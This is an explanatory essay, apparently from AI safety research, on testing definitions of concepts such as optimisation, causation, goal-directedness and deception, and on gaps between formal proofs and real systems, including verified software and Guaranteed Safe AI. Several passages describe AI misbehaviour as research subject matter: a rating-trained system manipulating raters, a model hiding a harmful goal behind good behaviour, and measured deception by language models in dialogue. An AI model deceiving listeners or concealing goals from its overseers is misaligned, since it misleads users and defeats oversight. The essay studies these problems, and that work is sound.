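A system penalised only for lying can still mislead people with true statements, so even a precise definition of lying misses much of what people mean by deception. To find such gaps, researchers can work out what a concept must imply and check whether the definition implies it too, or look for counterexamples. They can also check whether the defined quantity relates reliably to other defined quantities, see whether independent definitions agree, and measure the quantity in existing systems.

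The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. In 1950 he proposed that a good replacement should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and simple. The similarity need not be complete. People once used "fish" for any animal that lives in water, including whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could state more general truths about the animals it covers. Carnap thought one could ask whether an explication is satisfactory but not, strictly speaking, whether it is correct, because the old concept is too vague to settle that question.

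Safety researchers have less freedom than zoologists in how they define terms. If an engineer's definition of "safe water" leaves out germs, people will get ill even if the definition is useful for research.

Wentworth sets a stricter standard for True Names. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he says the "acid test" is to prove, both mathematically and empirically, that systems satisfying the definition also have the other properties people intuitively expect. This tests only whether the definition is sufficient, so zero mutual information can pass as a definition of secrecy over a channel even though secrecy doesn't require it.

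### Deriving what the concept must imply

Researchers can list the properties that any acceptable definition must have, then try to prove that some definition has them all or that none can. The model for this is information theory. Suppose that the information $I$ gained from learning that an event happened depends only on the event's probability, is greater for less likely events, and adds up for independent events, so that $I(pq) = I(p) + I(q)$. The only functions with these properties are

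$$I(p) = -k \log p,$$

where the positive number $k$ sets the unit. Claude Shannon used a similar argument in 1948 to single out entropy, which is the average of this quantity.

In August 2023, some alignment researchers tried to do the same for optimisation. They wanted to measure how much optimisation an action performs, given a default distribution $p$ over finitely many outcomes (what would happen without the action), the distribution $p_a$ that the action produces, and a utility function $u$. They required that:

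1. The score changes continuously with $p$, $p_a$ and $u$.
2. Multiplying $u$ by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding a constant to $u$ makes no difference.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Choosing between two actions at random earns the correspondingly weighted average of their scores.

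They also wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't be expected utility under another name.

Unfortunately, the six formal requirements come close to forcing exactly that. By the sixth, the score is the expected value of some function $v$ of the outcome. By the fifth, $v$ ranks all distributions in the same order as $u$. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that $v = \alpha u + \beta$ for some positive $\alpha$, and the fourth requirement fixes $\beta$. The score is therefore

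$$\alpha \,\big(E_{p_a}[u] - E_p[u]\big),$$

where $\alpha$ can depend on $p$ and $u$ but not on the action. This is just the rise in expected utility, rescaled. The researchers called the result moderately strong evidence, rather than proof, that no good measure meets all their requirements, because some clever choice of $\alpha$ might still be interesting. (There is an outright contradiction if $u$ may rate all outcomes equally. Shrinking $u$ towards a constant never changes the score, but the score must suddenly become zero when $u$ reaches the constant, which breaks continuity.)

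An impossibility result like this tells researchers what they could give up. Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the sixth requirement. His measure starts with a way to compare distributions that ignores whether a change is good,

$$D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{p'(x)},$$

and gives an action that raises expected utility the smallest value of $D(p\,\|\,p')$ among all distributions $p'$ that are at least as good as $p_a$. Suppose the town's water is safe with probability 50% by default and an action raises this to 90%. The action scores about 0.74 bits. An action that achieves the same and also repaints the waterworks scores no more, because the repainting was unnecessary. Tossing a coin to decide whether to act makes the water safe with probability 70%, which scores only 0.13 bits rather than half of 0.74.

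Yudkowsky had earlier proposed scoring an outcome by how unlikely the default was to do at least as well. This score fails the fifth requirement. Suppose that three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has expected utility 3 and scores $\log_2 \tfrac32 \approx 0.58$ bits. An action that leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has expected utility 2 but scores $\tfrac12 \log_2 3 \approx 0.79$ bits on average.

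That counts against Yudkowsky's measure only if the fifth requirement is reasonable, and one reader doubted that it is. If somebody wants money and a menial job pays more than a successful armed robbery, the requirement implies that the robbery takes less optimisation, even though it is much harder. The researchers accepted that optimisation could sensibly mean achieving something difficult rather than something desirable. A list of requirements can therefore misdescribe a concept, so proving that no definition meets every requirement does not necessarily show that the concept has no good definition.

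The default distribution causes another difficulty. Suppose a friend is driving someone to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. To measure the friend's optimisation, the passenger must compare the actual journey with one where the driver turns at random. But the passenger actually expects to reach the airport whichever way the car turns, because the friend knows the way. To construct the default, the passenger must first identify the agent and then imagine the world without its influence, so a definition that relies on this comparison can't also be used to find agents.

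### Looking for counterexamples

A definition can handle many ordinary cases and still fail on one unusual case. This has happened several times with proposed definitions of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. These definitions matter for safety because any rule against causing harm needs one.

Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This test fails if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her throw.

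In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of a cause that represents a case with variables and equations. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after certain changes to other variables. If Billy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Further conditions rule out a similar argument for Billy's throw.

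The first revision followed a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, retells. A prisoner dies if $A$ loads $B$'s gun and $B$ shoots, or if $C$ loads and shoots his own gun:

$$D = (A \land B) \lor C.$$

$A$ loads $B$'s gun, but $B$ doesn't shoot, and $C$ shoots and kills the prisoner. $A$ clearly didn't cause the death. But the 2001 definition counts $A$ as a cause because it allows a change in which $B$ shoots and $C$ doesn't, and then the death depends on $A$. The revised definition of 2005 requires that the prisoner still die if only part of this change takes place. If only $C$'s action changes, nobody shoots and the prisoner survives, so $A$ no longer counts as a cause.

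Other counterexamples remained. In one, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote. The 2005 definition makes the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because the antidote would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) responded by combining the definition with a theory of what normally happens. Halpern and Pearl had claimed that a cause under the 2005 definition is always a single event rather than a combination, but the same paper showed that the 2005 revision had lost this useful property.

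The 2015 version is simpler and allows a variable to be held at its actual value but not changed to a hypothetical one. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so if that fact stays fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, and her throw is a cause. This version also avoids an odd result about elections. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the earlier versions don't count the two opposing votes as causes of the win, but they do if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes. In that case, eight of the winner's supporters could have switched to the third candidate, and then one of the opposing voters could have produced a tie by doing the same.

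The repaired definition, from 2015, has its own drawback. If lightning and a dropped match are each enough to burn down a forest, it counts only the two together as a cause, not either one alone. Halpern argues that adding variables for how the fire came about gives the expected answer. This is often sensible, but the verdict then depends partly on the choice of variables, and two people can reach different verdicts about the same fire. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the "right" one and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful, which is close to Carnap's view.

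*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a 2022 post, describes how researchers can organise such a search. One person, the Builder, argues that a plan is safe, using as few assumptions as possible and making each as plausible as possible. The Breaker looks for a counterexample that satisfies the assumptions but leads to a bad outcome, or that makes an assumption look implausible. The Builder then fills the gap or adds an explicit assumption that excludes the case. They are cooperating, so the Breaker should look for counterexamples that rule out many similar plans at once. If vague terms such as "agent" or "optimisation" keep getting in the way, they need definitions.

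For example, suppose the Builder proposes to train an AI system to be helpful by rewarding behaviour that people rate highly. The Breaker replies that a system that pursues only high ratings would do equally well in training, and might later manipulate the people who give them. The Breaker doesn't have to show that training will produce such a system. Because the ratings would be the same for a helpful system, the Builder needs some other reason to rule it out.

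The post argues that a definition may not have to withstand unlimited optimisation, as a True Name would. Its example is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from its best-rated options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose a trusted source of actions causes a catastrophe with probability one in a million. If the agent draws from the best-rated 1% of that source's actions, it multiplies the probability of any event by at most 100, so the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000. The guarantee weakens as the agent becomes more selective, but the designers know by how much and can set a limit.

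A commenter objected that the method encourages researchers to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The Breaker might persuade them to abandon ordinary training methods instead of investigating whether the danger arises. The post's author replied that a Builder may offer evidence on that question, and suggested that the problem might be how people use the method. The reply is fair, but a rare counterexample still deserves more weight when a powerful search will optimise against the definition.

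Counterexamples can also come from existing systems. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth describes one he found in financial markets. Coherence theorems imply, roughly, that if nobody can reliably extract money from a system through a series of trades, the system behaves as if it maximised a single expected utility. An efficient market can't be exploited this way, so Wentworth tried to work out its utility function. He then came across a known result in economics that such a market need not have one.

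The reason is that a market's willingness to trade depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders. Wentworth gave no full numerical example, but a simple one has two traders. Ann always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google shares, and Ben does the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each company. If they are equally rich, the two shares have the same price. But if earlier trades left Ann with five sixths of the wealth, the prices must satisfy

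$$\frac{\text{Apple}}{\text{Google}} = \frac{\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac56 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac16}{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac56 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac16} = 2.$$

The market as a whole owns the same shares in both cases, but it exchanges them at different rates. No single utility function over its total holdings can produce both rates.

A system can be unexploitable without behaving like a single utility maximiser. The theorems rely on an unstated assumption that preferences don't depend on how a system reached its current state. If the utility function could instead depend on the entire history, almost any behaviour would maximise some utility function. Wentworth responded by revising the theory of ideal agents.

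### Relations with other concepts

A definition is more credible if it fits into a reliable relationship with other definitions. Wentworth takes early physics as his model. Force can be defined by how far a spring stretches, and this is a good definition outside experiments with springs mainly because force measured this way equals mass times acceleration for all sorts of objects. A pull that accelerates a 1-kilogram cart at 2 metres per second squared will accelerate a 2-kilogram cart at half that rate, whether the cart is wood or iron. Newton had to work out several concepts together, and the law connecting them was evidence that he had the right ones.

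Researchers apply the test by defining each quantity separately and then checking the predicted relation in new cases, or proving it if the concepts are mathematical. Separate definitions are essential because the relation could otherwise be true by definition. For example, if physicists could identify force only as mass times acceleration, F = ma would hold automatically and provide no evidence for the definition.

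The concepts that alignment researchers use to describe agents don't yet fit together in this way. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as modelling its surroundings and pursuing goals. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists have good equations for the chemistry behind this behaviour, but Wentworth points out that they have no method for deriving a goal or a world model from those equations.

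He also says that one sign of a bad definition is that its theorems need strong assumptions to reach weak conclusions. He suspects theorems about modularity, the division of a system into fairly separate parts, would have this problem because the usual measures of modularity are crude. The tiling theorems for updateless agents seem to have it too, since they come close to assuming the trust they are meant to prove.

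A strong relation between two formal concepts doesn't by itself connect either of them to the concern. For instance, satisfying the axioms of rational choice is closely related to maximising expected utility, but an agent that does both can be extremely dangerous. A relation connects a formal concept to safety only if at least one of the related quantities is something people care about, such as how many of the town's residents get ill.

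### Independent definitions that coincide

The most famous success of this kind is the definition of computability. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted a precise definition of a function whose values a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel, developing a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. These definitions look very different, but mathematicians proved that they define the same set of functions.

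This agreement would have been surprising if the definitions had captured only arbitrary features of their notations. It also fits Wentworth's suggestion that people should be able to extract the same True Name from many different instances of a concept. But agreement wasn't enough for Gödel, who doubted Church's proposal until he saw Turing's analysis. Turing argued from what a person with pencil and paper can do. Such a person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, looks at a limited number at a time, and has a limited number of states of mind.

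Independent definitions can also omit the same thing. All the definitions of computability ignore how long a calculation takes. This doesn't matter when the question is which mathematical problems have a mechanical solution, but it does when the question is whether a spy can break a code. A private key is computable from the public key even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe, so someone relying on these definitions would wrongly conclude that the spy can break the code.

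The logician Georg Kreisel showed in 1967 how a proof can sometimes connect an informal concept to a formal one. His example was logical validity, the informal idea that a sentence is true under every possible interpretation of its terms. For sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and so on, let $D$ be the set of sentences that logicians can derive from the usual rules, $\mathit{Val}$ the set of informally valid sentences, and $M$ the set of sentences true in every interpretation that set theory can describe. Kreisel's argument has three steps:

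- Every derivable sentence is valid, because each rule obviously preserves truth under all interpretations. So $D \subseteq \mathit{Val}$.
- A sentence that is true under every possible interpretation is true under every set-theoretic one. So $\mathit{Val} \subseteq M$.
- By a theorem that Gödel proved in his 1929 doctoral dissertation, every sentence in $M$ is derivable. So $M \subseteq D$.

Together, these give

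$$D \subseteq \mathit{Val} \subseteq M \subseteq D,$$

and all three sets must be the same. The argument squeezes the informal concept between a sufficient condition and a necessary one, then proves that the two conditions are equivalent. It never has to define the informal concept, but people have to accept the first two steps on informal grounds.

For practical concerns, the sufficient condition and the necessary condition usually aren't the same. Suppose engineers want tap water never to contain more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. If the river contains no chlorine and the pump works, a sufficient condition is that the controller never orders more than 4. A necessary condition is that the daily average at the tap is no more than 4. A controller that sends a short burst of 10 into a large tank meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so these conditions don't determine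 whether it is acceptable. Having both is still more informative than having one, because engineers can accept systems that meet the sufficient condition, reject those that fail the necessary one, and investigate the rest.

### Measuring existing systems

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure something they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to investigate a test's construct validity, roughly whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Since psychologists have no perfect measure of anxiety to compare a test against, they check whether scores behave as their theory predicts. For example, scores on an anxiety questionnaire should rise before an exam, agree with other measures of anxiety, and not just reflect how well people read.

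Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, applied similar checks to AI systems. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Let $R$ be an agent's average performance on a task, $R_0$ the performance of random choices, and $R_c$ the best performance possible with the agent's capabilities. Then

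$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}.$$

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, but its measurements of the blocks are noisy, so it should take several. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model could average 17 with careful measuring, and its actual average is 16. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible improvement over random towers. To estimate $R_c$, the average a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model performed the steps of a task separately.

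Researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. All the models measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. After measuring each block once, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated a comment that it should probably take more measurements, but it continued without taking them.

The models came out in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Two other measures, persistence in rebuilding a tower that kept falling and the number of measurements taken, gave mostly the same order. Goal-directedness also differed from performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when tested separately on building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Psychologists look for these kinds of agreement and difference, but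 all the tasks involved stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

The larger gap for safety is that the researchers measured only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model trained to give short answers might take few measurements because it is trying to be brief. It would get a low score even though it was pursuing a goal. This matters because people worry most about goals that nobody gave the system.

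Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of such unassigned goals. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a target square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Some wrong moves would approach the key by chance, so the 75% figure is hard to interpret by itself. But when there were two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

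With the door gone, the model still reached the target in 98.9% of runs and made the best move 97.2% of the time. Anyone looking only at these averages could easily miss its tendency to move toward the key. Arghal and colleagues also found traces of a rough map in the model's internal activity, including its own position and the target's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. They argue that researchers need evidence from both behavior and internal activity, because a system with a harmful goal could behave well whenever that served its goal.

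Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising for that goal predicts its behaviour. Suppose a mouse is near a black hole and ends up inside whichever way it runs. Every strategy is then optimal for reaching the black hole, so even random running looks the same as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that no system is goal-directed towards something it can't affect, which may exclude this case, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how one models the mouse. (In Everitt and colleagues' formula, random and best performance are equal here, so the score is zero divided by zero.)

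A more general difficulty is that the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With two mice, each may act on guesses about what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

These are good reasons to specify the goal and the model of the environment, but they don't show that the resulting measurement is subjective. Speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, yet two people who choose the same frame will agree on a car's speed. Researchers can measure how well behaviour fits any goal they write down, but in practice they may not write down the dangerous one.

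Researchers have also measured deception in several ways. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines it by its effect on the listener. Its measure, belief misalignment, is how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after each message. Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance it has one. An honest answer might lower this to 5%, and a lie might raise it to 95%. An earlier measure counts only how much beliefs change, so it scores both answers the same because each moves the buyer's belief by 45 percentage points. Belief misalignment gives the honest answer an error of 0.05 and the lie an error of 0.95.

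The definition's measure matched human judgements of deception more closely than any other measure tested. In conversations with eight models, about 26% of turns were deceptive even when the instructions seemed harmless. Training a model to avoid deception reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. This reduction is weaker evidence for the definition than the match with human judgement, because a model trained against a measure may learn to exploit the measure's flaws.

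The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so an honest mistake can count as deception. By contrast, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The two definitions give different results for a salesman who sincerely believes in a garage that isn't there and for a liar whom nobody believes. Unlike the definitions of computability, they don't converge on a single concept.

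Intention is also harder to measure than false belief. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes four mistakes researchers must rule out before inferring a deceptive mechanism from behaviour. Even if they find such a mechanism, its goal may come from the instructions, the training or the surrounding software. If a model misleads a buyer after being told to bring buyers to a showing, that is little evidence that it has a deceptive goal of its own.

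### The successor criterion

Under the proof-based criterion for successors, an agent may build a successor only after proving, in its own theory, that doing so achieves its goal. This criterion does best on the test of relations because it is closely connected to central results in mathematical logic. Those connections explain exactly why it blocks some harmless successors, but they are little help in determining which successors are safe.

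| Test | Result for the proof-based criterion |
|---|---|
| Required consequences | It should let an agent approve a successor that reasons as well as it does and whose choices it can't predict. By Löb's theorem, a consistent agent can't do this by trusting its own theory's proofs. |
| Counterexamples | It isn't sufficient, because a controller whose goal is to poison the water can meet it. It isn't necessary either, because a program that accepts no successors can be safe. |
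| Relations | It has exact relations to provability, consistency and soundness, but no established relation to practical outcomes. |
| Independent definitions | Trust based on expected utility can favour a successor that nobody has proved will succeed, so the two definitions disagree. |
| Measurement | The Darwin Gödel Machine selects changes by benchmark scores instead of proofs, so its results don't measure this criterion. |

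## From a proof about a model to a claim about a real system

A good definition of safe water protects people only once engineers have written it in a formal language, proved that a program satisfies it and connected the program to a pump. Suppose they write the chlorine controller in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They add a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every input.

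Even when the verifier reports success, the specification may differ from what the engineers meant. For example, they may have capped each dose at 4 milligrams per litre but forgotten that the program can order two doses in the same minute. The plant may also not behave as the proof assumes, for example if a pump delivers three times what the program orders. Or the verifier may have reported success without finding a proof. The trusted computing base is everything that has to be right for the guarantee to hold, including the specification, the verification tools, the operating system and the hardware.

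### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that this four-way handshake is secure, and others proved the security of the encryption that uses the key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack that lets someone decrypt or forge traffic on such networks. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), one commentator tries to explain how the attack was possible despite a formal proof.

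The attack makes a device reinstall a key that it is already using. The device then repeats values that it must never use twice with the same key, which weakens the encryption. The 2005 proof showed that the handshake keeps the key secret and that neither side is deceived about whom it is talking to, and the attack violates neither property. It didn't cover how devices install keys, and the separate proof about the encryption assumed that these values never repeat. Both proofs could therefore be correct while the handshake and encryption were insecure together.

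After an attack like KRACK, engineers need to know whether devices broke one of the required properties or the properties were insufficient. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* uses an automated prover to answer this for KRACK and several other attacks. The answer determines whether engineers should fix the devices or improve the list of properties.

The Wi-Fi standard has more than three thousand pages, so modelling all of it is a lot of work. According to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), no earlier formal model was detailed enough to detect the KRACK attack, and nobody had formally argued that the patches worked. Its model includes the handshake, the encryption, a sleep mode and the interactions between them. So formal methods can find this flaw, but the model that could find it came three years after the attack, when people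 already knew from it which details mattered.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such gaps in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The researchers read the code for unstated assumptions and ran the servers while duplicating network packets, interrupting disk writes and producing spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it, and they also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months.

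| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that links the verified program to the network and disk) | 11 | A server erases its old backup before the new one is safely on disk. |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing requires a request to take effect only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reports success after the prover crashes. |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

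Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. One of them involved code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function listed the requests a lagging server had missed, calling itself once for each request. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function computed the right list, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it used.

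IronFleet's program ensured that each request took effect only once, although its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the safeguard off, and the altered program still passed verification. A bank that used the altered program could withdraw a customer's money twice if the network duplicated a packet. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the property they had proved as not including this guarantee. They added a comment to the code to explain this. Whichever definition of the property is right, a programmer who assumed the broader one would have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

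The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program should have checked that anyone who can see a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post wasn't empty, a check that could never fail because the program had just established that the post contained the word "Uploaded".

The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build tool, which read the verifier's error count and stopped before the line reporting that the prover had crashed. If the prover crashed, the tool accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. All the critical tool bugs were outside the core components that reason about proofs.

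### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the verified systems' distributed protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But all four unverified systems had protocol bugs, so the absence of any in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

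Other verified software has also done well. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that tested 11 compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, and found more than 325 bugs. Only 11 were in CompCert, the verified compiler in the group. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the hired testers made sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood these attacks.

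Fonseca and colleagues attribute the protocol result to redundancy. A verified component can violate a property that the engineers meant to prove only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a matching mistake that hides it. This protection is strongest when the two mistakes have different causes. If one person misreads an instruction and writes both the program and the specification from that misreading, the program will pass verification.

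The bugs were also concentrated in interface code that is typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base. Testers can therefore use a proof to decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that examines only this code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose using the same approach for AI systems. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides evidence that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. This evidence can be a proof, but weaker assurances such as a bound on the probability of failure also count.

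The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate the real world, which means allowing for at least everything that could really happen. Suppose the engineers require between 0.5 and 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the model allows the pump to deliver anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 times what the controller orders. Any order from 0.56 to 3.63 milligrams per litre is then provably safe, and the engineers don't need to know exactly what fraction of the order their pump delivers.

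A wider range makes the assumption more likely to hold but the proof harder. If the model allows the pump to deliver anything from 0.2 to 3 times the order, an order must be at least 2.5 to guarantee disinfection and at most 1.33 to stay within the cap. No order satisfies both, so the engineers can't prove any controller safe, even if their actual pump works perfectly.

### Modelling people and specifying harm

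The main criticism is that nobody knows how to write the world model or the specification for the cases that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach partly as a way to use AI systems that might exploit human psychology and so are no longer safe to talk to. A critic commenting on the post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. The critic also asked how much economically valuable work would be left if the plan is to restrict such systems to tasks that people can verify.

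It is easy to write a sound overapproximation of human psychology by assuming that a person might do anything after reading any message. But like the wide range for the pump, this assumption makes it impossible to prove any useful system safe. A narrower model would have to rule out some reactions, and nobody has a theory of people that justifies doing so.

One advocate suggested specifying that a system may influence people's minds only by achieving real-world goals they agreed to in advance. A critic replied that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly under this rule. The specification also needs a way to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, and work on corrigibility has not found one either.

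Defenders answer the charge that they promise perfect safety by pointing out that the 2024 paper accepts a range of verifiers and doesn't always require a proof. The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection about human psychology, because a bound on the probability of harm still needs a definition of harm and a model that gives the right probabilities.

Gödel's completeness theorem, which Kreisel used, guarantees proofs only of statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms. Another advocate was therefore wrong to argue that it guarantees a formal proof of any safety property a system really has. If the axioms don't include the pump's maximum output, they are compatible with pumps that overdose, so no one can prove from them that the water is safe, even if the real pump never overdoses.

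Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can show that the model is wrong. The critic in the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* liked the proposal's plan for monitoring, but thought it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. A flow meter would expose the faulty chlorine pump, but monitoring would miss a germ that nobody measures, and some of the overdosed water might reach the town before anyone reacted.

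The world model can also be learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods for measuring the error introduced by the simplification. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution and later updates. A pump model that is right on 99.9% of days still leaves the town exposed if it is wrong during floods, when the river carries the most germs.

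### The UK programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

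In November 2025 the programme dropped its machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop. Ammann writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this work went to mathematical tools instead. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

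According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved the focus to cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove properties of production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which argues for this work, describes eight-week sprints that let teams keep adjusting their ambitions. The whole programme ends in 2027, but Ammann, who now directs it, still hopes to extend its methods to energy, transport and medical devices.

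The new focus suits the method because programming languages have exact rules, so a model of a program can be much closer to the real thing than a model of a town or a person. Even one of the more sympathetic readers of the guaranteed safe AI proposal thought most of it was immature and singled out software security as the part worth saving. But success there would be little evidence that anyone can specify harm to people.

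### Known bad cases

Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will mainly be trusting the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to audit carefully. An audit that relies on reading the specification can miss errors, even though specifications are often shorter than programs. Fonseca and colleagues admit that they didn't notice at first that IronFleet's specification allowed a request to take effect twice.

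A more systematic check is whether the specification rejects behaviour that everyone agrees is wrong. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that should swap the case of a letter and leave every other character alone. A language model wrote a specification that covers only lowercase letters and requires only that each become some capital letter. A program that turned every lowercase letter into Z would satisfy it. The verifier accepted this specification for the correct program, but it also accepted an empty specification.

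In mutation testing, researchers make small deliberate errors in a correct program and see whether the verifier rejects the broken versions, called mutants. *MutDafny* (2025) does this for Dafny programs. In the letter example, the weak specification scored 0.36 on a measure based on mutants, the empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. The empty one scored above zero only because the verifier rejected a mutant when it couldn't complete an unrelated range check. Engineers also can't tell from the score what to repair. The weak specification needed a stronger requirement on the output and had to apply to more inputs.

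Mutation-based checks of a specification catch only the errors that somebody thought to introduce. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a program that should pick the odd numbers out of a list. Given 5, 2, 3, it should return 5, 3, but a weak specification that ignores order would also allow 3, 5. A mutation-based method accepted this specification, while ordinary tests with known answers exposed the flaw. The method can also reject good specifications when a task has several correct answers, because a changed output may still be correct.

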